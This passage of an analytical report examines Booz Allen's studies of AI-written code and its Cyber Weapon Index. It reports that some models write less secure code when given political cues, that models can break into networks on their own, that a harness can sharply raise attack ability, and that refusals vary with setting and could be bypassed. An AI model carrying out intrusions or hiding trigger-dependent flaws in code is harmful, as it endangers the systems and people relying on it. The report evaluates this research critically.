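Booz Allen says its findings are consistent with other studies. The appendix cites work by CrowdStrike, an American security company that had tested DeepSeek-R1, an earlier DeepSeek model. The designs of the two studies overlap a good deal, as both include a PayPal task, a financial institution in Tibet, and a football fan club as a harmless comparison.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives much more detail about the sample and the scoring. The company combined 50 tasks with 121 prompt variations and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the responses as a check, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

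DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no political or customer reference. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt specified an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests made on behalf of Falun Gong.

The two studies' findings conflict on American customers, though. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relayed a *Washington Post* report. The companies tested different models, so both results could be right. But CrowdStrike's work supports only the broader point that political context can affect code quality, not the claim that Chinese models write worse code for the US government.

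CrowdStrike also thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values might have taught it to associate terms such as "Uyghurs" with negative traits, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Another possible explanation, from the *Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, is that the training data contained lower-quality code from Tibetan projects than from American ones. That would fit CrowdStrike's finding that the model wrote better code for American customers.

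The closest thing to a replication of Booz Allen's result came in October 2026 from Hirundo, a company that modifies Chinese models to remove their political alignment. Hirundo had a compact version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, then ran working attacks against the resulting apps (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*). Apps for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one.

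This is useful support for an effect of nationality in Qwen, and a successful attack is a clearer measure than an undefined score. But with only 190 apps in each group, a 19% difference passes the usual test of statistical significance only if more than about half of the apps were hackable. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers the fix.

*SecDrift* (2026) found that mentioning an industry in the prompt had no significant effect on the security of the code a model wrote. The choice of model mattered more, with vulnerability rates ranging from 11.6% to 16.1% among models that reliably produced code. This doesn't refute Booz Allen's findings, because an industry is a milder cue than a government or a banned group, but it suggests that agencies would learn more from testing each model than from looking at where it comes from.

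Those tests would have to be recent, because Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot and by September 2026 was testing Kimi K3, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.8, all newer than the versions in the coding study. The Chinese developers do not appear to have replied publicly to the study. Booz Allen used the study to call for blocking Chinese models from government work, and announced its partnership with OpenAI later the same month.

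### The Cyber Weapon Index

On September 2, 2026, the firm published the Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of nine American and nine Chinese models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks (Booz Allen, *The Offensive Frontier*, 2026).

A model's index score is the average of its vulnerability research score and its intrusion score. The first measures whether the model can find flaws in finished software without seeing the source code. The second measures how far it gets through an attack on a test network, both with and without a working login. Booz Allen relied on network traffic and security logs to establish what each model had done, which is a strength because a model's own account of its success may be wrong.

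| Model | Country | Rank | Vulnerability research | Intrusion | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | US | 1 | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | US | 2 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 3 | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 5 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 6 | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | US | 15 | 0 | 27 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder | China | 18 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Booz Allen says only Anthropic's Claude Mythos can carry out a full intrusion alone, but its table lists four models as reaching the final objective, administrator control of the network. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found this confusing and concluded that a model has to succeed reliably to get full marks.

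### How a harness changed the ranking

The models in the ranking worked without a harness, which is software that connects a model to tools and memory and keeps it on task. An attacker would probably use one. When Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet a harness, the model rivaled Mythos.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which ranked 15th, and describes a 67-point gap closing. Booz Allen published no index score for Sonnet with the harness, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Some of the gain may also reflect willingness to attack more than skill, since the firm found that a model may refuse an attack in one setting and carry it out when it has different tools or instructions.

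Booz Allen concludes that organizations should assess the whole system, including the model's tools and permissions. Its own result supports that advice and makes the ranking a poor guide to what someone could do with a particular model. The firm has not measured the full abilities of Chinese or open-weight models (those that anyone can download) with optimized harnesses.

### The flaw that nine models missed

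The vulnerability research score combines an easy test with a hard one. In the easy test, the firm planted a flaw in a small program, and models from both countries scored close to the maximum. The hard test required working through a great deal of low-level machine code to find a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. All nine "frontier API models" (leading models that the firm accessed through their developers' online services) scored zero on it.

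The difficulty came from the subtlety of the flaw as well as the amount of code. One model analyzed the right component correctly but then dismissed it as safe because the flaw looked harmless.

Booz Allen then says that Anthropic's leading models did identify the flaw, and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web noticed the contradiction and suggested that the zeros apply to the scoring, not to every attempt. Alternatively, the nine may not have included those Anthropic models.

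The easy test has a similar problem. Eight of the 18 models scored zero on vulnerability research, which would make little sense if all 18 had done well on the planted flaw. Perhaps only the nine leading models did well.

### Limits and later updates

Sanabria liked the index's fairly simple design but noted that Booz Allen doesn't say what the attacks cost, and an expensive attack might not be worth the money to a criminal. He also assumed that the attacks met no resistance. Booz Allen does call the network "defended" and lists intrusion-detection sensors, but doesn't say whether any defense blocked a model or only recorded its actions.

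Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute put the top models in a different order. The institute has models attack simulated networks, including a corporate network where the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Booz Allen had put Mythos 34 points ahead of Sol. Different networks and supporting software could explain the disagreement, but it is a good reason not to rely on one ranking.

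Booz Allen's ranking was also soon out of date. Within a week, by Sanabria's reading, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed the intrusion test, as Mythos already had. A reissued edition of Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) keeps the original text and adds revised results.

By October 28, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models. It ranked Claude Opus 5 first and placed three models at what the firm calls the "autonomous frontier". The highest intrusion score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American model. The leading Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, runs on a user's own computer, so its developer can't monitor or block an attack.

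The October results also show that a model can score low because it refuses the task. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 declined to carry out attacks because Booz Allen lacked the special access that some developers give to approved testers. Someone with that access, or with a way around the refusals, might find these models much more capable of attacks than their ranking suggests.

### The Guile product

Booz Allen launched Vellox Labs Guile, a defense against AI attackers, on the same day as the index. Guile plants false signals in a network to lead an attacking AI away from real systems and toward decoys (Smith, 2026, *Booz Allen*). It records how the attacker responds and can trigger the customer's existing security controls to contain the attacker.

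In the launch announcement, Booz Allen (2026) credited a 95% drop in successful attacks to "coordinated Counter AI playbooks" and did not name Guile as the cause. Management later gave investors the same figure for Guile. The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified the figure and that it helps to sell the product.

The announcement doesn't say which models attacked or whether they had a harness. These details matter because most of the 18 models in the original index never gained full control of the network, even without Guile. A test against Mythos, or against Sonnet with its harness, would be much better evidence of whether Guile works.

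## What the firm has told the government about AI policy

Booz Allen also advises the US government on AI policy, through expert groups and in its own publications. Most of its recommendations would speed up the government's use of AI or pay for more testing. Its most disputed proposal would keep Chinese models out of government systems and critical infrastructure.

### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

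In February 2024, the firm joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which NIST created to support its new AI Safety Institute and help carry out President Biden's AI order. The consortium had more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. Its first tasks included developing guidelines for red-teaming, risk management and watermarking AI-generated content.

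Booz Allen said it would support three working groups, on capability evaluations (measuring what a model can do), red-teaming, and safety and security. It offered its knowledge of national security, generative AI and adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on AI models).

By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. Members presented a template for reporting on risk management, research on whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment of safeguards against misuse. NIST credited this work to the consortium as a whole, so its account doesn't show what Booz Allen contributed. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is unclear what happened to the consortium, or Booz Allen's role in it,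 after that.

Booz Allen also said it took part in the AI Governance Forum at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank. It gave no details of what it did there.

### Rozanski's advice to the Senate

*Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Rozanski, 2023) gives a much fuller account of what the firm wanted. Rozanski wrote it for Schumer's December session on national security.

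Rozanski said armed forces have used fixed algorithms, such as those in land mines and missiles, for at least a century. Newer AI can learn from data and speed up decisions, and America's rivals want it too. He expected the largest gains to come from combining AI with other technology, such as cyber and space systems. But attackers were already targeting AI models. They could corrupt a model's training data, plant malware, fool the model with misleading inputs, extract sensitive information from it, or steal the model itself.

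He asked the government for clear goals, money and incentives so that companies would know what to build. He wanted companies to develop systems together because he thought none could do the job alone.

He asked Congress to fund trials and wider use of generative AI for office work, intelligence reports and software. He said the technology was not ready to deploy in command and control, the systems commanders use to direct forces, but that experiments there should continue.

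He also asked for research on how people and AI systems behave together, which he called one of the most underinvested priorities in national security. He said officials needed to know what might trigger unexpected behavior and how to stay in control, especially with autonomous systems. He predicted that testing would be the "biggest bottleneck" in buying AI, and asked Congress to give the Pentagon's testers guidance and money.

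That last request is probably the most useful, because an agency without enough testers has to either wait or deploy a system it doesn't understand.

None of Rozanski's recommendations would restrict what AI developers may build. Three months earlier, he had told a university audience that AI was in some ways as scary as nuclear technology and took far less money and time to acquire, according to Kogod School of Business' *Booz Allen Hamilton CEO Talks National Security Implications of AI*. He expected someone to turn any new technology into a weapon "on day one". His answer to that danger was mostly faster adoption and better defenses.

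### Responses to two presidents

Two of the firm's AI leaders welcomed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in a Booz Allen announcement. John Larson called it the most comprehensive federal action on AI policy so far. He said the firm wanted agencies to benefit from AI without intruding on civil liberties or harming parts of society. Alison Smith, the firm's director of generative AI, said that making AI safer required perspectives that represent the broader population. She urged companies to build in safety measures early.

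Booz Allen also used the order in its marketing. The announcement promoted an event on "principled AI" whose speakers included the head of Credo AI, a company in which Booz Allen had invested. The firm's brochure *Workforce Transformation in the Age of AI* (2024) cited the order's testing and training requirements.

After President Trump revoked Biden's order, his administration asked the public to help shape an AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 eligible responses, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, a page run by the federal research office NITRD. It is not clear whether Booz Allen sent one or commented on the January 2025 order that called for the plan.

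Booz Allen applauded the release of the finished plan in a post on X and called AI a "strategic imperative". The post survives in an unofficial copy of the firm's feed. Matt Calderone, then the firm's chief financial officer, also mentioned the plan's emphasis on American leadership. In *Accelerating Mission Outcomes Through Tech Investment*, Calderone (2025) called AI the biggest technology wave of the next few decades. The article appeared in the firm's magazine, *Velocity* (2025), which has a notice that its articles do not necessarily represent the firm's views.

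Booz Allen does not appear to have published a detailed response to the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which Holland & Knight described as a "wartime‑speed" agenda. Rozanski also wanted the government to move faster, but he advised Congress to fund the people who test AI, whereas the strategy lets a board waive some requirements.

### The proposed block on Chinese models

The firm's most detailed proposals came with its June 2026 study of AI-written code. Booz Allen recommended that the government block Chinese and other "untrusted" models by default in its own systems and in critical infrastructure. It argued that agencies could already do this under their powers over supply chain risks, and that Congress should pass a law to make the policy last.

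The block would also cover the software supply chain, so a contractor could not use a Chinese model to write a program for an agency, even if the finished program contained no AI. Contractors and infrastructure operators would have to trace where their software came from and remove Chinese models from their coding tools and running systems.

Booz Allen's recommendations would give other private companies more freedom. They could use an untrusted foreign model for sensitive coding if an independent party had tested it, a contract controlled its use and the company kept monitoring it. For high-risk work, the firm advised them to choose American or allied models by default.

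The firm also wanted American developers to work with the government on cheaper models that could become "the global default". It recognized that startups often choose Chinese models because they cost less and work well enough.

In its main argument, Booz Allen compares Chinese AI models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and the government later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The firm expects the problem with AI to be worse because developers are adopting Chinese models faster and spreading code written with them through many more products.

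Booz Allen also argues that a US block is "symmetric" because China already does the same to American companies. Chinese regulators must approve generative AI services and have not approved any leading American model, and data laws make it hard for American vendors to serve the Chinese government. That may be a reasonable argument about trade, but an agency can't judge from China's restrictions whether a particular model is safe to use.

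### Origin or test results

A rule based on country of origin doesn't fit well with the firm's own evidence, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 wrote the most secure code. Kimi was also among the models that most strongly refused politically sensitive tasks, so an agency might still have good reason to reject it. But the agency would learn that by testing Kimi, and it could run the same tests on an American model. Booz Allen says that models must prove trustworthy, but it doesn't set a standard that a Chinese model could meet to be used in government.

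The best defense of the block is that tests can miss flaws. A model might write good code in every test but worse code after some phrase that no tester thought to try. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warned, in a joint report with the House's China committee, that ordinary evaluations may not detect how Chinese models differ. This is a serious reason for caution in a weapons program, where a hidden flaw could be very damaging. It is harder to reconcile with Booz Allen's advice to private companies that independent testing, with a contract and monitoring, is good enough for sensitive code.

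The government has not always trusted American AI companies, either. In March 2026, Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* contrasted the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek with the supply chain risk designation at issue for Anthropic. The designation is harsher than a ban on using a company's products because it forces other companies with government ties to cut their links with that company.

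The Huawei comparison works better for cost than for control. Network equipment makers usually supply updates and repairs for years, which can give them lasting access to a customer's network. But an open-weight model can run without a connection to its developer. The remaining danger is the model's behavior and the code it writes. An agency can inspect that code, although standard scanners may miss its flaws.

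Tracing software's origins would help an agency decide which code to inspect. But Booz Allen also says that code from Chinese models will be "untraceable" once developers build it into products. New records could cover future software but would help much less with programs already in use.

### The value of open models

A block would also have a drawback. Stanford HAI (2025) and two other Stanford groups told the White House that open innovation gives the United States a strategic advantage. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), IBM's chief executive praised the plan for prioritizing "open innovation". Neither was defending Chinese models in particular, and Booz Allen's proposal would still let agencies use open models from American developers.

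The House Homeland Security Committee found that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance customers wanted. If the government imposed a block before one did, contractors would have to pay more or accept weaker tools.

Startups would probably be most affected by this. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated an 80% chance that a startup was using a Chinese open model, according to Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*. This is one investor's rough estimate. Andreessen Horowitz is Booz Allen's partner in bringing startups into government, and some of the startups they want to help might have to replace their models first.

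A block on government use would not stop attackers either. The House committee described a series of breaches at South Korean financial institutions in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A bank that keeps DeepSeek out of its own software can still be attacked by someone who uses it.

### What Washington has done

Federal policy has moved partway toward the firm's position. On June 26, 2026, three weeks after Booz Allen published its study, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order became public in October, as *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reported. The order names only one Chinese developer, and an agency can request an exception if it has a compelling reason.

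The order is broad in one respect, since it also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). This coverage resembles Booz Allen's call to extend restrictions into the supply chain.

The timing does not show that the firm influenced the decision. Mullin relied on a review by a federal acquisition council. His main concern was that sensitive data could reach the Chinese government, which is a different problem from insecure code. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the response from China was that the ban overstretched the concept of national security.

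In July, the government was considering restrictions on companies' use of Chinese AI as well, according to Cooper (2026) in *CNBC*. Depending on the details, these could go further than Booz Allen's proposal, which would let many companies keep using Chinese models after testing.

In their November report, the House committees also used the Huawei comparison and called for an American alternative and better knowledge of which models organizations are running. These recommendations are close to Booz Allen's, but the committees had opened their investigation in April, before the firm published its study. They also examined whether US strategy left companies choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

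### What changed and what stayed

Before any of these policies existed, Booz Allen told NIST in its *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement* (2019) that people need to be able to audit AI systems to understand how the systems reach conclusions. In its 2021 submission, the firm also expressed concern for the people a system would affect.

Booz Allen emphasized equity most in 2023. That year's edition of its magazine, *Velocity*, included an article by Larson and Ramon Hill on building a diverse, equitable and inclusive future with AI, along with features on the environment and climate. In its press release for the early 2025 edition, the firm highlighted AI systems, cyber resilience and data-based decisions. The release is only a rough guide to that edition's contents, but the firm's major AI publications of 2026 also deal mainly with security.

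In February 2025, Booz Allen ended its diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, citing a Trump order that pressed federal suppliers to drop such practices. According to Bloomberg Government's *Booz Allen Scraps DEI Programs in Reaction to Trump Orders* (2025), the firm planned to close the department that ran them, remove diversity goals from employees' and executives' priorities, and delete references to "DEI" from its communications and training. Although the programs concerned its workforce rather than its AI methods, Booz Allen had linked the two in 2023, when Smith said that safer AI required diverse perspectives.

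Booz Allen can appear to say whatever its client wants to hear. It praised Biden's order, then praised a plan that grew out of Trump's replacement for that order. The web version of its coding study, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, now uses "SI" in place of "AI".

The interest in speed and competition did not begin with Trump. When a national commission on AI issued its final report in 2021, Escaravage warned that the United States could lose its edge in the technology, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Industry Experts Share Insights on AI National Security Commission’s Final Report*. He also called for an "intense focus on an ethical approach." In a 2023 article reproduced in Booz Allen's *Credo AI*, Larson and Schaefer rejected an across-the-board slowdown in AI development. They wanted teams to look for dangerous behavior in closed test environments, then monitor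 systems in real use with people involved. The firm's 2026 guidance on AI agents gives much the same advice in more detail.

The firm's core advice on testing and governance therefore seems to have stayed the same, but it expressed less public concern for equity once the government turned against the idea. The change may be weak evidence of what the firm's leaders believe, since ignoring the order would have put a contractor's revenue at risk. Booz Allen would show its independence more clearly by publicly opposing an AI policy that its main client favored, but it does not do so in any of the statements described here.

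### The firm's commercial interest

Most of the policies Booz Allen favors would create demand for services it sells. Rozanski asked Congress to fund AI adoption and testing, and in the same statement he promoted the firm's data work for the Pentagon. Booz Allen's *Civil Government* offers agencies responsible AI frameworks that follow "evolving AI policy", so a rule change by either party can bring in new business. The firm needs that business because it was counting on AI to help its civil division grow again after job cuts, according to Washington Technology's *Booz Allen's AI blueprint for customers and the company itself* (2025).

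A block on Chinese models would create work finding the models, replacing them and checking the code they had written. In its policy recommendations, Booz Allen mentioned its investment in tools for testing foreign models. The exception for independently tested models could also bring it private customers. Booz Allen's partner OpenAI makes some of the possible replacements.

The firm also says it has tripled its venture capital commitment to $300 million, so policies that help young companies sell to the government could raise the value of its investments.

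The advice could still be right, since a company that works inside so many agencies is well placed to notice that testers lack money or that nobody knows which model wrote a program. But Booz Allen could recommend a ban, test the models and then earn money from replacing them. Agencies could reduce that conflict of interest by hiring one company to test models and another to replace those that fail.
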